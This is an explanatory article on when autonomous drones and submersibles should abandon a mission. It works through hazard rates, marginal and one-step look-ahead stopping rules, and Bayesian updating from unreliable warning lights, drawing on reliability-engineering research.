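# Mission value against the risk of losing the vehicle: when an autonomous vehicle should abandon its task

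## What does a vehicle gain by carrying on, and what can it lose?

An autonomous vehicle operates without a person at the controls, and sometimes it should leave its task unfinished. For example, a drone might be halfway through a one-hour flight to inspect a power line, with twenty of forty spans photographed, when a warning light indicates that one motor is running hot. The motor may be about to fail, or the temperature sensor may be faulty, and nothing on board can determine which. The drone can carry on and photograph the other twenty spans, or it can return with half the pictures. Reliability engineers, who study how and when machines fail, call returning early a *mission abort*, which means giving up a task before it is finished to save the vehicle or protect others.

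This drone is invented, but its job is ordinary. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) lists power-grid inspection among the usual uses of drones, along with wildfire monitoring and delivery. The drone has to fly close to a high-voltage line to photograph it, and the line gives off electromagnetic interference that can damage the drone's electronics (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024, *A new self-adaptive mission aborting policy*).

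By carrying on, the drone gains *mission yield*, the value a vehicle produces by carrying out its task. How yield builds up depends on the task. *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies*, a research review by Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues (2023), distinguishes missions that succeed or fail as a whole (delivering a parcel), missions made of several parts (a train calling at a string of stations) and missions in which any fraction can succeed (surveillance). Line inspection is similar to surveillance. Pictures of twenty spans are worth roughly half as much as pictures of forty, but they may be worth very little if the grid company needs an unbroken record.

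### Three different losses

If the drone turns back, the grid company loses the rest of the inspection. It has to pay for another flight, or any cracked insulator the drone missed stays up until somebody notices it another way.

If the drone crashes, its owner loses the vehicle, any pictures still on board and every later job the drone would have done. Sun and colleagues cite a Washington Post count of 20 large Air Force drones that crashed in major accidents in 2015, a record at the time. Because of these losses, researchers in this field usually rank the vehicle above the task. Rodrigues and colleagues describe survival as typically the higher priority, and *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature* (Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein, 2025) makes the same case for satellites and aircraft, whose failure can cause irreversible economic loss and even casualties.

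If the drone comes down on a road, or falls across the conductors and starts a fire, the harm falls on people who had no stake in the inspection. The loss of the vehicle is a poor measure of this harm. A drone can be wrecked in an empty field without hurting anyone, or it can strike a line worker and still fly home.

Mission-abort models mostly assign one cost to a failed mission and another to a lost vehicle, with harm to others included in the latter. Sun and colleagues count possible threats to human life as part of the cost of system failure. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) includes environmental damage in the cost of losing a component. This approach is reasonable if people are harmed only in crashes and all crashes are about equally dangerous. It doesn't work for a drone whose route home crosses a town, because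 turning back may reduce the risk of losing the drone while increasing the risk to people below.

### From hazard rate to survival probability

The *hazard rate*, written h, is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that the vehicle has survived so far. A drone in the air with a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour has about a 1% chance of failing in the next six minutes.

To get the odds over a longer flight, cut the flight into short slices of length Δt. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − h(t)Δt. The drone has to get through all of them, so the chances multiply, and as the slices shrink the product becomes

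S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Here S(t) is the probability that the vehicle is still working at time t, and the integral is the area under the hazard curve up to that time. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the formula simplifies to S(t) = exp(−ht).

Sun and colleagues quote an average of 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for emergency medical helicopters in the United States, about a third of them fatal. If the hazard rate is constant, it is 0.000045 per hour, and the probability of flying without an accident is 0.999955 for one hour, about 0.956 for 1,000 hours and about 0.64 for 10,000 hours. Although the risk on a single flight is very small, more than a third of such helicopters would have an accident within 10,000 hours.

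That figure is an average over all flights, most of which have no warning light on. The relevant figure for the inspection drone is the hazard rate when the light is on, which could be thousands of times higher. At 0.1 per hour, the drone would have a 0.905 probability of surviving another hour.

Hazard rates also change during a flight, and the shape of the curve matters as much as its average. The table compares three made-up curves for a one-hour flight, each with an area of 0.1 under it.

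| Hazard rate over the hour | Typical cause | Survives the first half hour | Survives the second, having survived the first | Survives the whole hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1 per hour | Gusts, birds, stray interference | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.905 |
| Falling steadily from 0.2 to 0 | Faulty assembly, which tends to show early | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.905 |
| Rising steadily from 0 to 0.2 | Wear, overheating | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.905 |

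The three drones have the same odds of surviving at take-off, but not halfway through the mission. By then, three quarters of the danger is over for the drone with the falling curve, so aborting mostly throws away pictures, while the drone with the rising curve still has three quarters of the danger ahead. The danger a drone has already survived should affect the decision to turn back only as evidence about the danger ahead.

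Most work on mission abort deals with rising hazard, often modelled as the result of *shocks*, which are sudden external events such as a burst of interference. In Levitin and colleagues' example of a delivery drone, shocks arrive at a steady rate, but each one overheats the filter that protects the electronics, so the next does more damage. The drone survives its first shock with probability 0.92, its second with 0.83 and its third with 0.75. At four shocks an hour, the middle of the range they consider, the hazard rate works out at 0.32 per hour before any shock, 0.69 after one and 1.02 after two.

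### Why the two probabilities conflict

After an abort, the vehicle can still fail during the *rescue phase*, the time between the abort and safety. When the delivery drone in the example aborts, it drops its payload, climbs to an altitude where shocks arrive at 0.4 times the earlier rate, and flies to its destination or an emergency landing site, whichever is closer. The rescue phase can take longer than finishing the job, and Sun and colleagues note that an abort may then be pointless.

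Two probabilities measure how well a rule for aborting works. The *mission success probability* is the chance that the vehicle completes its task. The *vehicle survival probability* (called "system survival probability" in the reliability literature) is the chance that the vehicle comes back, whether or not it finished. The two do not add up to one. A drone that aborts and gets home has survived without completing its task, while one that transmits its last picture and then crashes on the way back still counts as a mission success.

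That last case depends on what the modeller assumes about the end of the task. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a general scheme in which the journey back begins when the mission ends, for whatever reason, and the vehicle survives only if it completes that journey. Levitin and colleagues treat a vehicle that finishes its task as already safe, so in their model survival is always at least as likely as success. Their assumption suits a delivery drone that lands where it delivers. Modelling the inspection drone requires the general scheme, because it still has to fly home after its task.

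Aborting early makes a vehicle more likely to survive but less likely to complete its mission. Suppose the rule is to abort at the L-th component failure. Every flight that finishes before its third failure also finishes before its fourth, so raising L from three to four can only raise the probability of mission success. Karimi and colleagues show that this holds in general. But with a higher L, the vehicle flies on in worse condition. Levitin and Finkelstein describe the same pattern for shocks, where a more cautious rule lowers both the chance of mission success and the chance of losing the vehicle.

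Raising the delivery drone's required survival probability from 0.87 to 0.91 lowers its probability of mission success from 0.928 to 0.818. The drone flies 10 km in ten minutes, and the simplest rule is to abort if the first shock arrives within a set window after take-off, while most of the exposure is still ahead. Levitin and colleagues looked for the window that gives the highest expected mission success while keeping survival above the required level. It is under a second when required survival is 0.87 and about two minutes and seventeen seconds when it is 0.91. The survival requirement applies at the highest shock rate considered, seven an hour, while the success figure is an average over rates from one to seven an hour. The drone is a worked example with no flight data behind it, and the trade-off would differ for another vehicle.

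Comparing such options requires *expected value*, the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In their general description of the models, Rodrigues and colleagues suggest either maximising mission success while keeping survival above a fixed level, or putting a value on each and maximising the weighted sum. The choice between these methods is a version of the dispute over whether safety should be a limit or a penalty.

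Levitin and Finkelstein score a mission by adding the expected cost of lost vehicles to the expected cost of a failed mission, then dividing by the cost of a failed mission. Never taking off scores exactly 1, so a mission is worth flying only if it scores less than that. Suppose a drone costs ten times as much as a failed inspection, and the best available rule for aborting leaves a 5% chance of losing the drone and a 20% chance of not finishing. The score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the flight is worth making. If the drone costs twenty times as much as a failed inspection, the score is 1.2, and the drone should stay on the ground even with the best rule for aborting. The score is calculated before take-off, so it can't be used to decide when a drone already in the air should turn back, because the odds have changed by then.

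### A short history of the research

Engineers planned aborts long before anyone had a general theory of them. Hyle, Foggatt and Weber's *Apollo Experience Report* (1972) covers abort planning in NASA's crewed Moon programme. The earliest mathematical model that Rodrigues and colleagues found is Filene and Daly's, from 1974. In that model, a crewed flight aborts once the number of detected computer failures passes a threshold, however much of the flight remains. Filene and Daly acknowledged that ignoring the time remaining was a drawback.

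The next paper, Myers's *Probability of Loss Assessment of Critical k-Out-of-n:G Systems* (2009), came 35 years later. It studied aircraft with redundant equipment, in which a system works as long as at least k of its n identical components do. After certain failures, the aircraft stops its mission and enters a recovery phase. In a classical reliability problem, the equipment has to last a fixed time. Myers saw that here it has to last either the full mission time or the time up to the abort plus the time to recover. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, Myers was the first to use the term "mission abort policy" and seems not to have known of the 1974 paper.

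Of the 59 papers on mission abort that Rodrigues and colleagues collected up to February 2023, 57 date from 2018 or later, and 40 appeared in a single journal, *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*. Gregory Levitin wrote or co-wrote a large share of them. An early paper, *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (2018), dealt with aircraft, submarines and other systems that suffer external impacts. In *Mission Aborting Policies and Multiattempt Missions*, Levitin and Xing (2024) still called the field "recently emerged", but two years later Levitin and Finkelstein called it "a well-elaborated discipline".

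Research on when to abort a mission covers some cases more than others. About 43% of the reviewed papers concern drones, and under 2% concern autonomous underwater vehicles. The typical model has one vehicle and one target, with the same conditions on the way out and the way back. The hazard rate depends on the number of shocks so far, and the vehicle aborts once that rate reaches a critical level. Rodrigues and colleagues found few models in which several vehicles can take over each other's unfinished work, or in which one event damages several at once. They also found few models of missions that can partly succeed, such as that of the inspection drone with its pictures of twenty spans.

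Later authors have identified further gaps and begun to fill them. According to *Mission based system emergency risk management* (2025), most models start with a brand-new vehicle and cover a single mission; its model includes the system's age at the start. Luo, Xing and Levitin (2025) object in *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* that most models also assume the vehicle detects every shock correctly, whereas real monitoring misses some shocks and reports others that never happened. The inspection drone's warning light could make either error. Levitin and Xing (2026) model money directly in *Optimal inspection timing in missions with expected profit-based abort policy*, with operating costs and profits, penalties for aborts and failures, and a reward for finishing.

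Rodrigues and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used these models in practice, and no paper that came with demonstration software. They warned that the gap between theory and practice may be difficult to study because many of the models were motivated by military uses.

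## When is one more hour no longer worth the risk?

A score calculated before take-off, like Levitin and Finkelstein's, shows whether a mission is worth starting. Once the vehicle is working, the choice is whether to continue a little longer or stop now. That choice is easiest to make if yield builds up steadily and the vehicle can stop instantly and safely.

A small submersible (hypothetical, like the drone) maps a lake bed directly beneath its support boat. It sends each measurement to the boat as it goes, and the crew can lift it out at any moment. Its seals wear, so its hazard rate rises the longer it stays down. Its yield per hour is v, its hazard rate after t hours is h(t), and the owner's total loss if it fails is L.

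### The marginal rule

Suppose the submersible is still working after t hours and the crew are thinking of leaving it down for a further short time Δt. The extra mapping is worth vΔt. The chance of failure in that time is about h(t)Δt, so the expected loss is h(t)LΔt. Carrying on pays as long as v is greater than h(t)L, and the crew should stop when

h(t)·L = v

Economists call a rule like this *marginal* because it depends only on the next small step. The maps already on the boat are safe whatever happens, so they don't affect the decision.

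The same answer comes from looking at the whole mission. If the crew plan to stop after T hours, the expected net value is

V(T) = v∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt − L(1 − S(T))

where S(t) is the probability that the submersible is still working at time t. The first term counts yield only for as long as the submersible lasts, and the second is L times the chance that it fails before T. Since S falls at the rate h(t)S(t), the slope of V at T is S(T)(v − h(T)L). The slope is positive while the hazard rate is below v/L and negative once it is above, so V peaks where the two are equal.

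Let v = 10, L = 1,000 and h(t) = 0.001t per hour. The submersible's hazard rate reaches the critical value, 10/1,000 = 0.01 per hour, after 10 hours. The survival probability is S(t) = exp(−0.0005t²), which gives the following values.

| Planned stop | Chance of losing the submersible | Expected yield | Expected loss | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.2% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 37.4 |
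| 10 hours | 4.9% | 98.4 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| 15 hours | 10.6% | 144.6 | 106.4 | 38.2 |
| 20 hours | 18.1% | 187.4 | 181.3 | 6.2 |

Staying out for 20 hours instead of 10 nearly doubles the expected yield, but the extra 89 units of maps come with an extra 132.5 units of expected loss. A plan to stay for 21 hours is worth less than leaving the submersible on deck. Stopping at 9 or 11 hours, close to the peak, lowers the expected value by only about half a unit. Following the rule also means accepting a 4.9% chance of losing the vehicle, which is determined entirely by v, L and the hazard curve rather than chosen by anyone.

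### Constant hazard, and data that go down with the vehicle

If the hazard rate is a constant h, the net value simplifies to

V(T) = (v/h − L)(1 − exp(−hT))

The second bracket grows with T, so a longer mission adds value only if the first bracket is positive. At a hazard rate of 0.005 per hour, v/h is 2,000 and the first bracket is positive, so the submersible should stay down until its battery runs out. At 0.02 per hour, v/h is 500 and the first bracket is negative, so the submersible should never go in. Stopping partway is not the best choice in either case, because the trade-off between value and risk is the same every hour.

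This changes if the submersible stores its maps on board and the owner loses them along with it. After t hours a failure costs L plus the vt of data collected so far, and the rule becomes

h(t)(L + vt) = v

With the original numbers, the condition becomes t + 0.01t² = 10, which moves the stopping time from 10 hours to about 9.2. The shift is small because 92 units of data add little to a loss of 1,000. If L were 100, the same change would move the stopping time from 100 hours to 27.

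Even a constant hazard now produces a stopping time. At 0.005 per hour, with v and L as before, the submersible should come up after 100 hours, once it is carrying enough data to be worth protecting. Mathematicians call this the burglar problem, which appears in Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* (2008). A burglar gets away with each job with probability β and loses everything he has stolen if the police catch him. If the average haul is μ, he should retire once his takings reach βμ/(1 − β). With a 95% chance of getting away each time, that is 19 average hauls.

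A submersible that transmits its data partway through a mission can work longer, because that data is safe even if the vehicle is lost. If it transmits everything at hour 9 and then goes back to storing data on board, the stopping point moves from 9.2 hours to 9.9.

### What the loss has to include

The marginal rule depends on an accurate estimate of L. L should cover what the owner would have had if the vehicle had survived, such as its resale value and the work it could still do, plus any costs of the failure, such as a search, a clean-up or compensation to people it harms. The purchase price is a poor guide to L, since that money is spent whether or not the vehicle survives.

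The owner can value the future work by starting from the last mission and working backwards. Suppose the 1,000 is what the submersible would sell for at retirement, and that nobody sells a replacement. On the final mission L is 1,000, the crew should stop at 10 hours, and the mission is worth 49.6. On the mission before that, a failure would also cost the owner the final mission, so L is 1,049.6 and the crew should stop at about 9.5 hours. With nine missions still to come, each starting with fresh seals, L is about 1,382 and the crew should stop at 7.2 hours. The nine missions add 382 to L, less than nine times 49.6, because the submersible may not survive to make them all and because the crew cut the earlier ones short to protect the later ones.

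If the owner can buy an identical submersible tomorrow, future missions can go ahead with the new vehicle, and the loss is only its price plus a day's work. L should therefore include either the cost of replacing the vehicle or the value lost by doing without it, whichever is smaller.

A cheap vehicle with few missions left should run for longer. In the example, the vehicle stops after 10,000/L hours, where L is the loss, so halving L doubles the running time.

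| Loss L | Stop after | Chance of losing the vehicle | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 hours | 1.2% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 4.9% | 50 |
| 500 | 20 hours | 18.1% | 97 |
| 100 | 100 hours | 99.3% | 296 |

In the last row, the owner is in effect using the vehicle up. It will almost certainly fail before the 100 hours are over, yet it is still the most valuable of the four to send out. This makes sense only if L really is 100. L can be high even for a cheap drone if it could fall on a crowd.

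Behavioural ecologists have a similar idea, the asset-protection principle, in which an animal's asset is the number of offspring it can still expect to have. According to *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, a review of theory, animals with few assets have little to lose and should take more risks. The review also describes a feedback: bold animals gather more resources and so have more to lose, much as a submersible should grow more cautious as data accumulate on board. The evidence from real animals is less clear. *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season, influence open-field exploration in the yellow-necked mouse* starts from the same principle, but as its title reports, two of the four factors it examined did not affect exploration.

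The value of future missions can change partway through a project, as it did for NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity. SpaceNews reported that NASA first planned up to five test flights over 30 Martian days, after which the project would end whatever state the helicopter was in. Under that plan, a crash on the fifth flight would not have prevented any later flights. NASA then extended the project, so a crash could now prevent later flights, which was, other things being equal, a reason to fly more carefully. However, *NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter to Begin New Demonstration Phase*, published by JPL, which ran the project, described the new phase as bringing "more risk overall", with one-way flights and more precise manoeuvres. NASA did not explain the decision in terms of v and L, but each flight had presumably become more valuable too, since the helicopter was now going to support the Perseverance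 rover's science.

A vehicle can also lose the chance to do future work without breaking. In June 2004 NASA considered sending the rover Opportunity into Endurance Crater, though it might not have been able to climb out. A trapped rover could still have studied the crater, so L was the value of everything it might have done elsewhere, less the value of what it could still do inside. NASA decided that the science was likely to outweigh the risk, according to JPL's *Mars Rovers Continue Unique Exploration of Mars* (2004). The rover tested the slope first. The plan, described in JPL's next update under the same title, was for it to roll in with all six wheels, back out to the rim and check its traction from its tracks before starting two to three weeks of work.

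### When time is the scarce resource

If the vehicle does the same job repeatedly, future missions matter in another way, because an hour at the end of a long, risky dive could have gone to a fresh dive. Ross (1969), in *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules*, studied a series of identical stopping problems judged by their long-run average return. If g is the best average any rule can achieve, the vehicle should stop when v − h(t)L falls to g, rather than waiting for it to reach zero.

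Suppose the crew need two hours between dives, either to fit new seals or, if the submersible has failed, to launch a replacement costing 1,000. It is then best to bring the submersible up after about 4.6 hours, which earns an average of 5.4 units per hour, compared with 4.2 for ten-hour dives. Ross pointed out that g is usually unknown in advance, so the result mainly shows the form of the best rule. In this example, though, the two conditions for the stopping time and g are easy to solve together.

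### When looking one step ahead is enough

The marginal rule is based only on the next moment, which can be a mistake. The theory of *optimal stopping*, which is about when to end a process with an uncertain future, gives a condition under which the rule is safe to use.

If time runs in steps, the equivalent of the marginal rule is *one-step look-ahead*: stop as soon as the return from stopping now is at least as great as the expected return from taking exactly one more step and then stopping. In symbols, if Yₙ is the return from stopping at step n, stop at the first n for which

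Yₙ ≥ E(Yₙ₊₁ | what has happened up to step n)

Ferguson calls a problem *monotone* if, once this inequality holds, it holds at every later step no matter what happens. Chow and Robbins introduced the idea in 1961. One-step look-ahead is optimal in a monotone problem with a limited number of steps, a result that *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) describes as a cornerstone of the theory.

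The proof works backwards. Suppose the test favours stopping now. Because the problem is monotone, the test would also favour stopping at every later step. At the last step but one, the only alternative to stopping is a single further step, so the vehicle would stop there. At the step before that, carrying on therefore means taking one more step and then stopping, which, by the test, is no better than stopping at once. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the present.

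Ross proved the corresponding result for continuous time. Under some technical conditions, the rule is optimal if the set of states in which it calls for stopping is closed, meaning that a vehicle that enters the set never leaves it. The submersible meets this condition because its hazard rate only rises, so the rate stays above 0.01 per hour once it passes that level. The submersible would still meet it if v fell over time, for instance because the crew mapped the most useful areas first.

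Christensen and Irle (2017) point out in *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* that in a monotone problem the same rule is optimal for every time limit. The submersible's crew therefore don't need to recalculate the critical hazard rate for each battery. If the battery lasts 12 hours, they should stop at 10, and if it lasts 8, they should stop at 8.

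The condition also covers hazards that depend on wear instead of time. In an exercise Ferguson based on *Replacement of periodically inspected equipment* (Derman and Sacks, 1960), a machine takes a random amount of damage each day and breaks down when the total passes a known limit. If it earns a fixed amount per day and a breakdown carries a fixed penalty, the look-ahead rule is to stop once the chance of a breakdown the next day, times the penalty, reaches the day's earnings. Damage never goes down, so the problem is monotone. With earnings of 10, a penalty of 1,000, a limit of 100 and exponentially distributed daily damage with a mean of 5, the owner should stop the machine when the damage reaches about 77. Sun and colleagues note that when the journey back takes no time, the mission-abort problem resembles the problem of when to service a machine according to its condition.

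### When looking one step ahead stops too soon

The condition fails if the hazard is high at first and then falls. Suppose the submersible's main danger is badly fitted seals, which tend to leak early. Its hazard rate is 0.02 per hour for the first two hours and 0.002 after that, with v = 10 and L = 1,000 as before. At the start, an hour's work earns 10 but carries an expected loss of about 20, so under the marginal rule the submersible never dives. Yet a 20-hour dive has an expected net value of about 116. The first two hours lose about 20 units on average, and each later hour earns about 8 if the submersible is still working. Any planned dive longer than about four and a half hours has a positive expected net value.

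Whether a falling hazard rate causes difficulty depends on which event the rate describes. In a fishing problem that Ferguson discusses, it is the chance of catching each remaining fish. A falling rate makes the next hour steadily less attractive, so in that problem a rising rate causes the difficulty.

One-step look-ahead can err only by stopping too early. If it favours carrying on, then carrying on is right, because taking one more step and then stopping is better than stopping now, so only a decision to stop needs a second check.

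Ross suggested comparing stopping now with carrying on for any fixed length of time. If no length of time beats stopping, and that will remain true afterwards, the vehicle should stop. Under this rule, the leaky submersible would launch. Ferguson illustrates the difference from one-step look-ahead with a process whose reward is 1 for stopping at once, 0 after one step, 2 after two steps and 0 after that. One-step look-ahead leads to stopping at once for a reward of 1, but Ross's comparison shows that continuing for two steps gives 2.

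Even that comparison can make the vehicle stop too soon, because it ignores what the vehicle may learn on the way. In Ferguson's example of paying for observations to estimate an unknown average, no fixed number of further observations is worth the cost, but it is worth taking one and then using the result to decide whether to go on to 41. A vehicle that can turn back after bad news has the same advantage over one committed to a fixed plan.

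Using several vehicles can also break the condition. Christensen and Irle consider two burglars who must retire together, each of whom loses only his own takings if the police catch him. If each has a 95% chance of getting away on each job, one-step look-ahead has them retire once their combined takings reach 38 average hauls. Suppose they have 30 and 8. If they do one more job and the police catch the richer burglar, his partner has about 9 hauls. A lone burglar should retire at 19, so the partner should continue, even though the pair met the test for retiring before that job. The same could happen with two submersibles that each store their own data, if one crew must recall them together. If catching one burglar means that the police seize everything, the problem becomes monotone again, because the pair are then effectively one burglar.

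The monotone condition is sufficient but not necessary for one-step look-ahead to be optimal. Abdel-Hameed (1977), in *Optimality of the one step look-ahead stopping times*, proved that the rule is optimal under other conditions too. Suppose a vehicle's hazard rate rises past the critical level and later dips just below it for a minute. The problem is no longer monotone, but the small gain from that minute can't make up for the risk of the dangerous hours before it, so the original stopping time is still the best.

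### Scoring the unfinished part of a mission

Some mission abort models measure yield by how much of the task the vehicle leaves undone. *Mission abort policy balancing the uncompleted mission penalty and system loss risk* (2018) weighs the expected uncompleted fraction of a mission against the risk of losing the vehicle, using a drone as its example. The drone aborts if a set number of shocks arrive before a set time, and the model is used to choose both the number and the time.

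If yield is proportional to the work done, this scoring method leads to the same decisions as the marginal rule. Suppose the full survey of the lake bed takes 20 hours and is worth 200. Stopping at 10 hours leaves an expected 51% of it undone, a loss of 101.6 in missing data, and the expected loss from failures is 48.8. The total loss is 150.4, which is 200 minus the net value of 49.6 in the first table, so minimising the total loss also maximises the net value.

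Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Control of Mission-Critical Systems*, give a similar rule for the navigation systems of line-inspection drones: abort if wear reaches a limit early in the system's life, and otherwise carry on. The time limit in this rule is harder to reconcile with the submersible's case, where the amount of survey remaining doesn't affect whether the next hour is worth the risk. The amount remaining does matter if an unfinished mission is worth nothing, or if the way home is itself dangerous.

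## What if an unfinished mission is worth nothing and turning back is dangerous?

A drone carrying a blood sample to a laboratory achieves nothing if it covers only nine tenths of the distance. If it turns back, it has to fly home with whatever fault made it turn, so the length of the journey home matters. The time left on the task also matters, unlike in the submersible's case, because a drone one minute from delivery can achieve the mission's whole value by accepting one more minute of risk.

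Sun and colleagues worked out when to abort such a mission if the vehicle can't be sure that anything is wrong. Their vehicle has to work for a fixed time H and is either healthy, defective or failed. It starts healthy, and its condition never improves. Some failures come without warning, and others follow a defect that may take an hour or more to cause one. A failure is obvious, but nobody can see directly whether a working vehicle is healthy or defective. The only evidence is a monitoring signal that arrives at regular intervals and is sometimes wrong. After each signal, the vehicle either aborts or carries on until the next one.

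C_m is the cost of a failed mission and C_s is the cost of a lost vehicle. A vehicle that aborts after n signals needs time w_n to reach safety, and w_n grows as the vehicle gets further from base. If the vehicle aborts and gets home, the owner loses C_m. If it fails at any point, the owner loses C_m + C_s, even if it had finished its task and was on the way back. These assumptions suit a drone that stores its pictures on board better than one that transmits them.

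### A single choice between turning back and finishing

Suppose first that the vehicle chooses only once. Let p_a be the chance that it fails if it aborts, and p_c the chance that it fails if it continues to the end and then goes home. Aborting costs C_m for certain, plus C_s if the vehicle fails on the way back. Continuing costs nothing if all goes well and C_m + C_s if it doesn't. The vehicle should therefore abort when

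C_m + C_s·p_a < (C_m + C_s)·p_c

If a drone costs ten times as much as a failed mission and has a 5% chance of failing on the way back, it should abort when p_c, its chance of failing if it continues, is above 0.15/1.1, or about 13.6%. The threshold is well above 5% because aborting gives up the mission for certain.

If the same drone has a 90% chance of failing whether it continues or turns back, it should continue. With C_m = 1, the expected loss is 10 if it aborts and 9.9 if it continues. The drone will probably be lost either way, but continuing gives it a 10% chance of finishing the mission.

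The inequality is easier to use when written in terms of survival. If s_a and s_c are the chances of getting home after aborting and after finishing, the vehicle should abort when

s_a / s_c > 1 + C_m/C_s

Turning back is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of survival by more than 1 + C_m/C_s, which is 1.1 for this drone. If the hazard rate is a constant h and turning back saves τ minutes of flying, the chance of survival rises by a factor of exp(hτ), so the vehicle should abort when hτ is greater than ln(1 + C_m/C_s). The journey home does not affect this result if it takes equally long whether the vehicle aborts or continues.

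### How much a red light should change the vehicle's mind

In practice p_a and p_c are unknown, because they depend on whether the vehicle has a defect. The vehicle keeps a *belief state*, its current probabilities for the conditions it can't observe, and updates it after every signal.

In Sun and colleagues' main example, the signal is a warning light on a drone that inspects power lines. The monitoring system compares the drone's velocity along three axes, its pitch rate and its yaw rate with their intended values. A statistical classifier uses the differences to estimate the probability that the drone is defective, and the light is red if that probability is above one half. The light is red 26.3% of the time when the drone is healthy and 89.9% when it is defective.

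If π is the probability of a defect before the reading, Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a red light as

0.899π / (0.899π + 0.263(1 − π))

If a drone starts with a 10% estimated probability of a defect, that estimate rises to about 28% after one red light, 56% after two and 82% after three. A green light is stronger evidence than a red one, and a single green after the three reds lowers the estimate to 38%.

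False alarms are so common that the starting belief matters a lot. A healthy drone would show about 42 red lights in a 160-minute flight, and would show three in a row about twice. If the drone had started from a belief of 1% instead of 10%, for example after a long run of greens, three reds in a row would raise that belief only to 29%.

These figures treat the drone's condition as fixed between readings. The full update also accounts for the chance that a defect began in the last minute, and for the drone still flying, which is mild evidence that it is healthy. It also assumes that the readings are independent of each other given the drone's condition, which could easily be false in a real aircraft. If a faulty sensor has stuck on red, the second and third reds add no information to the first.

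### Working backwards from the end

The vehicle gets another signal every minute, so it can also wait and decide later. To allow for this, Sun and colleagues work backwards from the end of the mission. Write F(t, π) for the chance that a vehicle with belief π fails within a time t. With N signals in all, a vehicle that has just finished its task only has to get home, which gives

V(N, π) = (C_m + C_s)·F(w_N, π)

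At each earlier signal n, the expected costs of the two choices are

Abort: C_m + C_s·F(w_n, π)

Continue: (C_m + C_s)·F(δ, π) + E[V(n + 1, new belief)]

Here δ is the time between signals. The last term is an average over the possible next signals, and it counts only the cases in which the vehicle survives to receive one. V(n, π) is the smaller of the two costs. The costs at the end determine the costs one signal earlier for every belief, and so on back to take-off. This produces a table of the better choice for each time and belief.

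The simplest version of the model, in which all the rates are constant, clearly shows the value of waiting. A healthy drone develops a defect at a rate of 0.00401 per minute and fails without warning at 0.001 per minute, while a defective drone fails at 0.0104 per minute. (The paper's appendix gives the last rate as 0.00104, but the formula beside it gives 0.0104.) The mission lasts 160 minutes, the flight home takes 25, and C_m and C_s are both 2,000. An hour into the mission, the drone faces these odds.

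| At minute 60 | If healthy | If defective |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing on the way back (25 minutes) | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| Chance of failing before finishing and getting home (125 minutes) | 27.0% | 72.7% |
| Expected cost of aborting | 2,070 | 2,458 |
| Expected cost of continuing to the end | 1,082 | 2,910 |

If the drone could decide only once, it should turn back when the probability of a defect is above about 69%. After three reds the probability is 82%. Turning back then costs 2,387 on average, compared with 2,574 for continuing to the end, so the drone should apparently turn back.

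But waiting one more minute before choosing has an expected loss of only about 2,302. The drone has a 78% chance of surviving to see a fourth red, in which case it turns back a minute later than it could have. It has a 22% chance of seeing a green, which lowers the belief to 38% and makes it worth carrying on. The possible saving outweighs a failure risk of under 1% during the extra minute. A single comparison therefore makes the drone turn back too readily, much as one-step look-ahead can stop the submersible too soon.

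Most defects tend to become more dangerous with age, so constant rates describe them poorly. Sun and colleagues instead split the healthy and defective conditions into a series of hidden stages, with up to 50 for the defect. Moving through these stages reproduces almost any pattern of ageing, and they prove that the resulting policy approaches the best possible one as the stages become finer. The belief state then contains dozens of probabilities instead of one, which makes an exact solution impractical. Their approximate method took an average of 5.75 hours, compared with 63.45 hours for the standard algorithm it improves on. This computation happens before the flight, so the drone only has to update its belief and apply the finished policy.

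### Early, middle and late in the mission

The best policy changes as the mission goes on. Early in the mission, the vehicle should abort if a defect is likely enough. Near the end, it should never abort, however bad the signals are. Sun and colleagues prove this on three assumptions:

- A defect makes failure more likely, and its hazard rate never falls as it ages.
- Worse signals are more likely to come from a defective vehicle than from a healthy one.
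- The time needed to get back never falls as the mission goes on, and turning back doesn't change the hazard rate.

The last assumption rules out vehicles like Levitin and colleagues' delivery drone, which climbs to safer air when it aborts.

Even a drone with a confirmed defect should finish its task if it is near the end. In the constant-rate version, turning back saves only the time left on the task, so it is worthwhile only when more than about 67 minutes (ln 2 divided by 0.0104) remain, which means before minute 93. At minute 120, for example, the average cost is 2,458 for turning back and 1,965 for finishing.

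So "abort once a defect is confirmed" can't be the best rule, although some earlier authors proposed something close to it. It would be sensible in ordinary maintenance, where an engineer can stop a machine at once and a worn part only gets worse. But a drone with a defect has to survive 25 minutes of flying before anyone can repair it, and if it aborts late in the mission, it gives up the whole value of the task to avoid a few more minutes of flying. The same reasoning explains why Yang and colleagues' rule for line-inspection drones has a time limit, which made no sense for the submersible.

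The last stage can also take up the entire mission. If failing the mission costs enough compared with losing the vehicle, the vehicle should never abort. With the constant rates above, that happens once C_m reaches nearly six times C_s.

There may also be a middle stage, in which the vehicle should abort only if the probability of a defect is neither too low nor too high. Sun and colleagues call this result somewhat counter-intuitive. They explain that a vehicle close to failing will probably fail on the way home too, so it might as well try to finish. This resembles the example with a 90% chance of failure either way.

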